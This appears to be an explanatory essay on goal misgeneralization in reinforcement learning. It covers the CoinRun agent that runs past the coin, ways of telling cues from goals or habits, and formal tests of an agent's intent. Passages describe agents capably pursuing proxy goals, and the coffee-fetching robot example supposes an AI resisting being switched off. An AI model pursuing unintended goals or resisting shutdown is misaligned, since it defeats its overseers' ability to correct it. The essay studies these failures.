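# When reliance on a correlated feature amounts to pursuing a proxy goal

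## An agent trained to reach a coin that runs past it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring what it does. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-reward behaviour becomes more frequent. The rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does is its policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable settings. Nobody writes the policy by hand, and nothing in the procedure specifies what the reward is for.

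Reward shapes a policy only in the situations that occur in training. The training distribution is the range of those situations and how often each occurs, and a situation of a kind that did not occur in training is off-distribution. A proxy is a feature that coincided with the rewarded outcome in training but may not coincide with it in other situations. This can cause problems because, as long as the two coincide, a policy that follows the proxy scores as well as one that follows the rewarded outcome, so the score doesn't show which of the two a policy follows.

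Outside the training distribution, the proxy and the intended goal can diverge, and an agent that follows the proxy may then look as if it has acquired a goal that nobody gave it. Much of the literature describes such agents this way. Whether that description is right, and what would make it right, is harder to determine than it seems. The standard example is a video game.

### The CoinRun experiment

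CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game that OpenAI built to study how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. A program generates a very large number of levels. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes each level as having a single coin at the end, with fixed and moving obstacles in the way. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin.

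In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with only the pixels of the screen as input. The agent started on the left, and the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the attempt at that level. After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in a random but accessible place and ran the agent again, with no further training. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

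The coin agent is the best-known case of goal misgeneralization. In the informal definition that Langosco and colleagues give, an agent misgeneralizes if it earns low reward off-distribution because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward. Their formal definition compares how well the behaviour fits a goal-directed agent with how well it fits an unoptimized device. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with reward in training but not in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of ability. Its definition does not require the agent to have an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it.

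Shah and colleagues reproduced the result with another training algorithm and another network. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier account of the same project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) found that a CoinRun model already published by other researchers also ran past the coin.

It is about right to say that the agent "generally ignores" the coin, but "wholly ignores" may be slightly too strong. The agent often picks up the coin because it often lies on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved right, with or without a jump, got it in 55.50%. They thought the gap of 3.63 points might come simply from the agent's better handling of monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that the agent's reward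 was nearly the same. Langosco and colleagues, who scored the outcomes differently, found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would.

The failure is also easy to reduce, at least in this game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often in the test, and randomizing more levels reduced the failure further. One reader of jbkjr and Langosco's post read the graph as showing a fall to about a third. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough to make the agent go after it anywhere.

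The 2% figure does not hold for every task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze tasks on the same plan and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour. Under ordinary training, about 1% was enough to prevent proxy-following in one maze, while the other two needed around 10%. In their explanation, scores run from 0 to 1 and the proxy misleads in a share α of training levels, so a policy that always follows the proxy loses at most α on average. If training only gets within some margin ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, training can still produce that policy.

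### Reliance

An experiment of this kind directly measures a counterfactual dependence. An agent relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest fixed, would change what the agent does.

The idea has an exact counterpart in work on text classifiers. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, discuss programs that judge the sentiment of a text and ought not to change their verdict when "Indian food" replaces "Mexican food". Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input that the program would have received had Z taken the value z, all else being the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

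f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, leaving aside a negligible set of cases. Reliance on Z is the failure of this condition, with a policy in the place of the predictor. If the policy acts partly at random, the thing to compare is the probability of each action.

Strictly speaking, the random-coin test measures reliance on the coin's position, and it finds little. The invisible coin is the cleaner intervention, since it changes only the coin's appearance. Reliance on the right-hand end is inferred by elimination. The agent's route hardly depends on the coin, so it must depend on something that stayed the same, and several things did. Langosco and colleagues point out that "navigate towards a tall, left-facing wall" would also fit the behaviour, and they ran further tests to distinguish between the candidates, including one with a wall that the agent could pass through. *Always travel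 to the right* is another candidate. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a short post on which goals training selects, notes that this goal might differ from "go to the end of the level" if the agent started somewhere other than the left edge, or if the level ended somewhere other than its right edge.

Better experiments can narrow that list. But they will still show only which features affect behaviour, and a feature can affect behaviour in more than one role.

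### Cue, goal or habit

The agent may be using "right" as a cue for the coin, meaning a feature that guides it by indicating where or what its target is. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so an agent pursuing the coin could do no better than run there. Running past a coin in plain view during the test is evidence against this reading only if the agent can recognise a coin in the middle of a level, and Langosco and colleagues allow that it might not. When jbkjr and Langosco looked inside a CoinRun network with visualization tools, they found one internal feature that picked out coins in ordinary levels, but none that did so independently of context once the coins were elsewhere. They called these results somewhat inconclusive.

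On the goal reading, the agent seeks the right-hand end of the level, whether or not the coin is there. People usually describe the case this way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states without qualification that the agent learns "go to the end of the level" rather than "collect the coin". Others are more guarded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that such policies behave "as if" in pursuit of a proxy goal. jbkjr and Langosco explain that they use "goal" in the sense of the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them.

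Alternatively, the agent may have learned to move right without pursuing any goal. On this habit reading, training strengthened something like "move right, and jump when there is an obstacle", and the response continues off-distribution. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, allowed for this possibility in an interview quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). Krakovna called "goal misgeneralization" more of a shorthand and said of the system, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something."

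Armstrong and colleagues observed their agent at the far right of a level, jumping against the wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. They concluded that the agent was clearly following the reward function for reaching the right-hand side. The scene is good evidence that the coin makes no difference to the agent, but it doesn't settle whether the right-hand end was its goal. If it was, the agent had already reached it and the jumping achieved nothing more, whereas a habit of moving right and jumping at obstacles would produce exactly this behavior. Someone who thinks the agent had this goal can reply that training episodes ended at the coin, beside the wall, so the agent never had a chance to learn what to do after arriving. That reply seems fair, so the scene is consistent with either a goal or a habit.

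The 2% variant does not help to choose between these readings either. If the agent used "right" as a cue for the coin, levels with a randomly placed coin would teach it that the cue is unreliable. If it sought the end of the level, they would not reward it for getting there, and if it had a habit of running right, they would break that habit. Such training produces a different agent under every reading, so it does not explain the original one.

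### Why the choice matters

All three readings are consistent with the agent running past the coin, but they imply different behavior if the agent becomes better informed. An agent that uses "right" as a cue for the coin's location should change course once it can tell where the coin is, because it no longer needs the cue. An agent whose goal is the right-hand end should keep going there, and better knowledge of the level will only get it there sooner. An agent running right out of habit should change only if the new information alters what triggers the habit.

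*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions should make incompetent failures rarer. But if the second model rates the wrong outcome highly, better predictions make the agent more effective at reaching it, so a repair that normally helps may do harm. In such an agent, one can at least say which model would be at fault. The CoinRun network has no separate components for predicting and rating outcomes, which is a large part of why its case is hard to diagnose.

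*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is functionally misaligned, whatever its internal representations are like. If so, the distinction between having the wrong goal and only behaving that way might not matter. This view is reasonable for judging behaviour that has already occurred, but it helps less in predicting what the system will do in a setting nobody has tried.

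### Capable failure and incompetent failure

Agents also fail off-distribution by no longer acting competently. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. Shah and colleagues turned another agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Langosco and colleagues say such failures risk only accidents caused by incompetence, whereas an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

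An experiment by Shah and colleagues gives the claim some support. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it trained alongside a bot that knew the order. In the test, the researchers paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its past reward. By following skilfully, it earned much less than the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by doing nothing or moving at random.

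The same division shapes safety research more widely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists misalignment and mistakes as separate areas of risk, and focuses its technical work on misalignment rather than mistakes.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how common capable failure will be. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of several 2025 language models into a part that is consistent across attempts and a part that varies. The varying share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more regular behaviour in small agents. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each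 one pairs of objects, a choice it had never faced in training. A model that gave each object a single score per agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Both findings can be right, since they concern very different systems and tasks.

How much there is to worry about depends on whether the agent is pursuing a goal or only following a habit. An agent can do worse than random without pursuing a goal, since a habit of copying its partner would have been enough to produce the disaster with the spheres. But the further claim, that the harm grows as the agent becomes more capable, requires an agent that uses its new abilities to reach the same outcome. An agent that seeks the right-hand end would do that, but one with only a habit of running right would not.

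## Using a feature as a cue to something else

If the coin agent ran right in order to find the coin, it was using "right" as a cue, and the coin was its target. Decision theory lets us state this exactly and work out what else such an agent would do.

### Where a feature enters the value of an action

Write f for a feature that an agent observes, s for a possible state of the world and a for an action. The value of the action is

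V(a | f) = Σₛ P(s | f) U(s, a) − C(a)

P(s | f) is the probability of state s given the feature, U(s, a) is what the agent gains by taking action a in that state, and C(a) is what the agent gives up by taking it. The sum runs over all the states the agent considers possible, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

The feature can affect this value as a cue, through the probability, because observing it makes some states more likely. It can also affect the value as a goal, through the utility, if the feature is part of the state and the agent gains by reaching it.

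Suppose a forager sees a lamp at night. The chance of food at a lamp is 0.9, food is worth 10 and the trip itself has a value of −2, so going is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Staying is worth nothing, so the forager goes. A second animal, a lamp seeker, values being at the lamp at 9 and food at nothing. It can see that the lamp is there, so going is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Both animals make the trip, and each would give it up for any alternative worth more than 7.

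Now both learn that there is no food at the lamp. For the forager, going is worth 0 × 10 − 2 = −2, and it stays. For the lamp seeker, going is still worth 7, and it goes. (This assumes that the forager believes the news. An agent whose belief did not respond to evidence would keep going too.)

The example suggests a definition. A feature f is a cue to a target for an agent if the agent relies on f while the state of the target is uncertain, and stops relying on it once that state is known. If t is the state of the target, the second condition is

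V(a | f, t) = V(a | f′, t)

for every action a and all values f and f′. This is close to the invariance condition for text classifiers, except that it has to hold only after the agent knows about the target. It also assumes that the feature doesn't change the cost of acting. A lamp that lights up a dangerous path would still matter to a forager that knew where the food was.

An agent can also value a feature for its own sake while using it as a cue to something else. Suppose a forager gets 10 from food and 3 from being near light. Going to the lamp is worth 9 + 3 − 2 = 10 before the news and 3 − 2 = 1 after it. The forager still goes, so someone who recorded only whether it went would conclude that it valued only the light. The drop from 10 to 1 would show up only if the experimenter offered the forager an alternative.

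### Three marks of a cue

An agent stops following a cue when it can see the target somewhere else. Suppose there is only one piece of food, and the forager sees it beside a rock that is no farther away than the lamp. The chance of food at the lamp falls to zero, so the lamp is worth −2 and the rock 8. The lamp seeker still gets 7 from the lamp and would lose 2 by going to the rock. This example depends on there being only one piece of food. If there might be food in both places and the trip to the rock cost 4, the rock would be worth 6 and the forager would sensibly go to the lamp. CoinRun meets the condition because each level has one coin.

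Other cues can also replace the lamp. If a smell indicates food with the same probability as the lamp, 0.9, a forager seeking food will follow the smell when there is no lamp, but a forager seeking the lamp itself has no reason to.

The weight an agent gives a cue also depends on how reliable the cue is. If the chance of food at a lamp is p, going is worth 10p − 2 to the forager, which is positive whenever p is above 0.2. If the only alternative is to stay at home, the forager therefore still goes when p falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If another trip is worth 4, the forager switches to it once p falls below 0.6. The lamp seeker's value of 7 does not depend on p, so a test of this mark needs a rival option that the forager would switch to as p falls but the lamp seeker would not.

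### Brunswik's lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied perception in the first half of the twentieth century, held that organisms never have direct access to the things that matter to them, such as the size of a distant object, and must infer them from cues that are only probably right. His lens model is a diagram of this process. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces it to an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. The cues are in the middle, and lines connect each cue to the thing it indicates on one side and to the person's judgment on the other. The strength of the first connection is the cue's ecological validity, and the strength of the second is its utilization.

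Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the lens model with a 1955 study in which ten clinical psychologists each judged the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's judgments and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. A researcher can use the model to ask how much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from cues that are only weakly related to IQ and how much comes from psychologists using the cues badly.

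Brunswik also thought that cues were interchangeable, which he called vicarious functioning. Adelman, Dhami and Kaufmann (2025), in *Vicarious Mediation and Vicarious Functioning*, give the example of pigeons, which navigate by the earth's magnetic field when cloud hides the sun. The pigeon's route stays much the same when the cue changes, which is good evidence that it was not simply seeking the sun. An experimenter who removed every cue but one would never see the pigeon switch between them.

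Brunswik held that when cues conflict, those of higher validity should prevail over those of lower validity. The passages collected in Wolf's *Brunswik's original lens model* (2005) describe this as a requirement of "proper cognitive adjustment" and a feature of a well-adjusted organism. It is therefore a standard for using cues well, and an agent can fall short of it and still be using a cue. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the rats in Brunswik's experiments matched probabilities, meaning that they chose each option about as often as it was rewarded. An agent that maximised the value in the formula would always choose the better option. The rats' choices still depended on reliability, but less strongly than the formula requires.

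An agent's failure to switch between cues doesn't settle whether it is pursuing a proxy goal either. Adelman and colleagues cite work on a rule called Take the Best, which uses only the most predictive cue and in some conditions does as well as far more complex strategies. They also point out that two perfectly correlated cues are redundant, so different people can succeed equally well using different ones. The coin agent's cues were also perfectly correlated during training.

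Utilization measured as the correlation between a cue and a person's judgments is not the same as reliance. Cues usually correlate with one another, so a person's judgments can correlate with a cue the person never looks at.

### Insects at a lamp

In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) filmed insects of ten orders in the field and used motion capture to record several species in a laboratory tent. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the light, with their backs tilted towards it. They rarely flew straight at it, although moths around a lamp look as if they are seeking it. On a scale from 1 (back leaning directly towards the light) to −1 (directly away), four species of moth and dragonfly averaged between 0.79 and 0.84. One of the dragonfly species averaged 0.17 when flown in darkness.

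One explanation is that insects use brightness as a cue to which way is up. Before artificial lighting, the sky was the brightest thing in view, even at night, so an insect that kept its back to the brightest region stayed level. Beside a lamp, the same response tips the insect sideways and steers it in circles. If it flies over the lamp, it turns upside down and dives to the ground.

If this account is right, the same light should do no harm when it comes from above. When the researchers shone an ultraviolet lamp up onto a white sheet stretched overhead, insects flew through beneath it and did not cluster around the lamp. Their paths were about 1.2 times as long as the straight-line distance they covered, compared with 3.2 times near a bare lamp. The lamp had a shield underneath, so insects seeking the lamp might have had trouble seeing the bulb, but the bright sheet was in full view and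 they did not fly up to it.

Several of the older theories also treat the light as a cue. In one, the insect takes the lamp for a gap in the foliage and flies at it to escape, so even a direct approach would not have shown that the insect wanted the lamp. In another, the insect mistakes the lamp for the moon, which it uses as a compass. An insect steering this way should keep the light on the same side of its body. In 37 recordings, insects circled the new lamp after the researchers switched from one lamp to another. In 25 of those, they reversed direction, which put the light on the other side.

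Fabian and colleagues also simulated an insect that tilts its back towards a light. Most of the simulated insects stayed trapped near the lamp, although the program gave them no goal of reaching it. When the researchers removed the tilting, the simulated insects dispersed.

The evidence against lamp seeking is strong, at least at short range. The study did not test what draws insects from farther away, but it cites an earlier experiment in which only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at it.

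It is less clear that the light meets the definition of a cue. Insects that had crashed or dived often righted themselves, climbed and turned over again, which doesn't look like an animal dropping a cue that has misled it. But most of an insect's other senses measure how fast it is rotating, not which way up it is, so it may have no better cue. Some insects apparently do have one, since three oleander hawkmoths flew level over the lamps in all 71 of their recorded flights. Vinegar flies also flew level, and the researchers could not explain either result. The tilting may also be a plain reflex that involves no estimate of "up". In that case, brightness is a cue only in the sense that the reflex evolved when brightness indicated which way was up.

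### Powers's test

An experimenter can also test what an agent controls by disturbing a quantity and seeing whether the agent restores it. William Powers, who brought the engineering theory of feedback into psychology, proposed this test. An agent controls a quantity if its actions cancel the effects that outside disturbances would otherwise have on that quantity.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, showed people four short bars of light on a screen, each drifting up and down under its own random disturbance. A single stick moved all four bars, two in one direction and two in the other. Each person chose one bar and held it steady. For each bar, Powers calculated how much it would vary if the stick movements were unrelated to the disturbance, and compared this with how much it actually varied. The bar that varied far less than expected was the one the person had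 chosen. When that bar was covered with cardboard, the person could no longer hold it steady, but covering the others had no effect.

In these experiments, the position of the stick typically correlated above 0.99 with the disturbance, which nobody could see, and below 0.1 with the bar that the person was watching. A researcher who looked only at correlations would have concluded that the bar was irrelevant, although the person could detect the disturbance only through its effect on the bar. When an agent controls a feature well, its actions may barely correlate with that feature even though it relies on the feature completely.

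The test can only check quantities that the experimenter has thought of. Powers counted at least 16 things that a person could hold steady with a single stick, including the gap between two bars. But the test can rule candidates out. The lamp-switching trials are in effect such a test, since an insect that controlled which side the light was on would have restored the light to that side.

Treating every quantity an agent defends against disturbance as its goal can be misleading, as catching a ball shows. Powers, however, called the preferred value of such a quantity a purpose.

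### The fielder

A fielder who runs to catch a high ball in baseball has a few seconds to reach the place where it will come down. In 1968, as McLeod and Dienes recount, Seville Chapman analysed the visual information available to a fielder as the ball approaches. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. Ignore air resistance, and let the ball travel horizontally at speed u and return to eye level after a time T. At time t its height above eye level is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing place is u(T − t). For a fielder already standing there,

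tan α = ½gt(T − t) / u(T − t) = gt / 2u

The factor T − t cancels, so tan α rises at a constant rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will go over the fielder's head, and if the rise slows down, the ball will land in front of the fielder. A fielder who runs so that the rise stays constant will arrive in time to catch the ball without working out where it will land.

Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) in effect applied Powers's test to this. In virtual reality, they altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight and watched how people ran. The runners moved as they would if they were cancelling any acceleration in the ball's apparent rise. Their movements did not fit the theory that fielders predict the landing place from a mental model of the ball's path, or the theory that they keep the image of the ball on a straight line.

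Later work has made this less certain. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) raised or lowered gravity by 10% in virtual reality. The resulting changes in people's running paths fitted a model in which people continually update a prediction of where and when the ball will land. The cancelling strategy could not reproduce these changes, even with extra adjustable settings. Under normal gravity the two models predict almost the same paths, which would explain why Fink and colleagues' results favoured cancelling. Researchers also disagree about which quantity fielders control. In the simulations of *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models*, a fielder that controls the speed of the ball's image catches many balls that an acceleration-cancelling fielder misses.

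In Aguado and López-Moliner's study, the running paths fitted best if people gave a weight of about 0.19 to the Earth's normal gravity and the rest to the simulation's gravity. The ball then disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and people pressed a button when they thought it was back at eye level. Their timing errors fitted a weight of about 0.5 for normal gravity. Running and pressing a button are different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people seem to have relied more on what they already knew once they could no longer see the ball, which is the kind of substitution Brunswik described.

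Whichever account is right about people, a fielder could catch balls by Chapman's method. Powers's test would then identify the steady rise of the image as what the fielder controls, even though the fielder's goal is to catch the ball. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people do not base their judgment of whether they can catch a ball on cancelling its optical acceleration. So even if people use optical acceleration to guide their running, they use something else to decide whether the run is worth making.

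The pop-up, a ball hit almost straight up, is a naturally occurring case in which a controlled cue misleads. Players learn on low balls, whose paths are nearly parabolic, and Chapman's method depends on that shape. High pop-ups can follow very different paths. According to Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015), research has found that fielders keep cancelling the acceleration even then. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes professionals staggering after such balls on calm nights, and practice seems to help surprisingly little. The paper suggests that the technique itself may be the limit. Someone who didn't know baseball and saw only the running might conclude that the player was pursuing something other than the ball.

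The steady image indicates that the fielder is running to the right place, and being there makes the catch possible. The image itself does not help to cause the catch, so it is not a subordinate goal, even though the fielder works to bring it about. Suppose a pair of goggles made the ball appear to rise steadily wherever the fielder stood. A fielder who relied on the image would stay put, and the ball would land somewhere else. On learning what the goggles did, a fielder who wanted the ball would take them off, but one who wanted the steady image for its own sake would have reason to keep them on.

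## Seeking a feature, as an end or as a means

An agent seeks an outcome if getting that outcome is part of its reason for acting as it does. A fielder who kept the goggles on for the sake of the steady image would be seeking that image. Knowingly causing an outcome is not enough. Drivers know that their cars produce exhaust fumes, but they aren't seeking the fumes, because they would make the same trip without them. The coin agent causes itself to be at the right-hand end of the level, but to tell whether it runs in order to be there, we need some way of working out an agent's reasons from the outside.

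### Intended outcomes and side effects

Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, which requires that the agent wants the outcome. The broader legal notion of indirect intent also covers near-certain side effects.

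The agent's beliefs matter too. In a much-discussed philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend it when he hit the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was.

### The formal condition

An agent's action may depend on what it observes, so the formal definition compares whole policies. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

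E(π) ≤ E(π̂ | Y, W)

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ is another policy it could have followed, and E(π) is the agent's expected total utility under π. Y is a set of variables, such as whether Bob gets the money. W is the set of circumstances, meaning chance events outside the agent's control, in which the guarantee applies. E(π̂ | Y, W) is the agent's expected total utility under π̂ if, in those circumstances, the variables in Y took the values that π would have given them. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if the condition holds for some available π̂ and would fail for any smaller choice of Y or W.

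Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 40, and he does not care about Alice's car. Setting the fire is worth 100 − 40 = 60, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Y contains only the insurance money, doing nothing is worth 100, so the condition holds and Bob intends to get the money. If Y contains only the destruction of the car, doing nothing is still worth 0 and the condition fails. The condition also holds if Y contains both, but the money alone is enough, so Bob does not intend to destroy the car.

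Y can contain several outcomes because sometimes no single outcome is reason enough. Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating is worth 9. If she were certain to get some of these benefits without donating, keeping the money would be worth 4 with one benefit, 8 with two and 12 with all three. Keeping the money is at least as good as donating only with all three, so she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which also comes with the donation.

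Restricting intent to the circumstances W excludes outcomes that happen by luck. For example, a program that recommends videos gains utility whenever its user watches, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The program intends only the watching that its recommendations cause, not the "watching" that happens while the user is asleep, which would have happened whatever it recommended.

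### Reading intentions from behaviour

It is hard to find out what a trained network believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. Let M be the environment and Γ(M) the policy that the agent adopts in it. Now fix the outcomes Y, in circumstances W, at the values they had under the original policy, and call the policy that the agent then adopts Γ(M | Y, W). The agent behaviourally intends the outcomes if

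Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M | Y, W)

again with nothing unnecessary in Y or W. In words, the agent changes course once the outcome is certain.

The two versions agree if the agent always adopts a policy with the highest possible expected utility, however the environment changes, and prefers its policy to the alternative only when it gains something by doing so. Guaranteeing an outcome that the original policy would have produced anyway doesn't change that policy's value. So if an optimal agent switches policies when the outcome is guaranteed, the guarantee must have made some other policy at least as good, which is the formal condition.

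The assumption about gaining something deals with ties. Suppose lightning were about to burn down Bob's garage whatever he did. Lighting a match and doing nothing would then both be worth 60. The formal condition would hold, since doing nothing would have become just as good, but Bob could still light the match out of indifference, and then his behaviour would not have changed.

### The coin and the right-hand end

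Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to CoinRun. As they describe it, the standard agent did not intend to get the coin, because it carries on to the end of the level even when the coin is directly in front of it. An agent trained with the coin in varied places stops heading for the end in that situation, so it did intend to get the coin. The full definition requires checking every combination of outcomes, which they did not do. They conclude that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the standard agent to run to the end.

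That conclusion is probably right, but putting a coin within reach doesn't quite guarantee that the agent will get it. The agent still has to take the coin, and it may not recognise one away from the wall. Also, if picking up the coin ends the level, as it did in training, a coin straight ahead stops every agent, whatever it seeks. The informative levels are therefore those where the coin lay off the agent's route.

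One can apply the same test to being at the right-hand end, although Ward and colleagues did not. The experimenter would have to guarantee that the agent got there whatever it did, for example with a moving floor that carried it. If the agent ran in order to be at the end, it should then stop running, or at least stop taking risks with the obstacles. If it kept running as before, that would be evidence that being at the end was not its reason.

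A cruder version is to look at what the agent does after it arrives, when the outcome already holds. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues saw jumping against the end wall did not change course. Langosco and colleagues gave the agent an end wall it could pass through, and it ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there. This is fairly strong evidence against "being at the end wall" as the intended outcome. The behavior still fits a goal of getting as far right as possible, because an agent with that goal would always have farther to go.

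Even the moving floor might not give a clear result, because the CoinRun agent loses almost nothing by running. Once arrival is certain, running and standing still are about equally good, the kind of tie Bob faced with the lightning. Training never gave the agent a reason to stand still when it had nothing to gain by moving. An experimenter could provide one by adding a small penalty for every move during training, with the coin still at the end of each level.

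### Guarantees that the agent cannot register

The moving floor also raises a more basic difficulty, because an agent can respond only to a guarantee it can detect. The networks in the CoinRun experiment had no memory and received one frame at a time, so they could not have detected that a floor was moving. A painted sign would be visible in a single frame, but a network that had never seen one could not interpret it. Further training could teach the network what the sign meant, but standing still at the sign might then be just one more habit.

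*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent only if it would change its policy in response to a change in the effects of its actions. By this definition, a trained network is usually not an agent, because it can no longer adapt once training has stopped. A thermostat isn't one either, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, as does a network together with its training process.

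Including the training avoids the problem but changes the question. Suppose someone trained a new CoinRun network in a game that gave the coin's reward whatever the network did. Nothing in that training would teach the new network to run right. This would show that the training process as a whole was directed at the coin's reward, but not what the original network was seeking.

So when behaviour stays the same, either the agent did not seek the outcome or it did not register the guarantee. A change in behaviour can also mislead. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, and one of their own tests on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, illustrates the problem. The model translated a foreign-language text containing dangerous instructions when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew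 how to do what the text described. The added sentence guaranteed that the user had this knowledge, and the model's behaviour changed, so the definition, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user that knowledge.

This is hard to believe. The model may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, which would put it in the same position as Louis with the pedestrian. Ward and colleagues also consider that it may have recognised the text all along, and that naming the subject made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They allow that the intention may then have been real.

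On either explanation, the added sentence changed more than the outcome. One useful control would be a sentence that named the subject without implying that the user already knew about it. Another of the GPT-4 tests has such a control. Told to make the user say "banana", the model dropped hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said "banana" but carried on when the user mentioned an apple instead. Naming a fruit was not enough to stop the hints, so it was probably the guarantee that changed the model's behaviour.

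### Means also pass the test

In the lightning example, Bob loses 40 when his garage burns, yet if it were certain to burn anyway, doing nothing would be as good as lighting the match. By the formal condition, he therefore intends to destroy his own garage. Ward and colleagues want their definition to work this way. Their coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has fetched the coffee. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it.

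Passing the test therefore shows that an agent seeks an outcome, but not whether it seeks the outcome for its own sake. If it does, the outcome is a terminal goal. If it seeks the outcome because it leads to something else, the outcome is an instrumental goal. (Instrumental goals differ from cues in that they help to produce the end. The lamp only indicated where the food was, but burning the garage brings in the money.)

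*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a small model to show that a good deal can depend on this difference. An agent starts in a waiting state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal state with a large reward, and then starts again. Suppose the large reward is 100 and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the waiting state. Repeating the loop then averages about 1 per step. Now suppose the agent's reward function wrongly assigns 5 to the intermediate state. The agent stays there, because 5 per step is more than the loop gives. Under the correct reward function it gets −1 per step, and no policy could do worse. The paper is about reward functions that treat people's means as their ends, but the arithmetic would be the same for an agent that had itself come to value a means as an end.

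### Breaking the link

To tell a terminal goal from an instrumental one, an experimenter can break the link between the means and the end and see whether the seeking stops. The net gain from obtaining a means is

G = t + (p₁ − p₀)e − c

where t is what the means is worth to the agent in itself, e is what the end is worth, p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of reaching the end with and without the means, and c is the cost of obtaining it. The agent goes after the means if G is positive. Breaking the link makes p₁ equal to p₀, which leaves t − c. An agent that values the means only as a means has t = 0 and stops. An agent that values it for its own sake continues if t is greater than c, so the test works best when the means is cheap to obtain.

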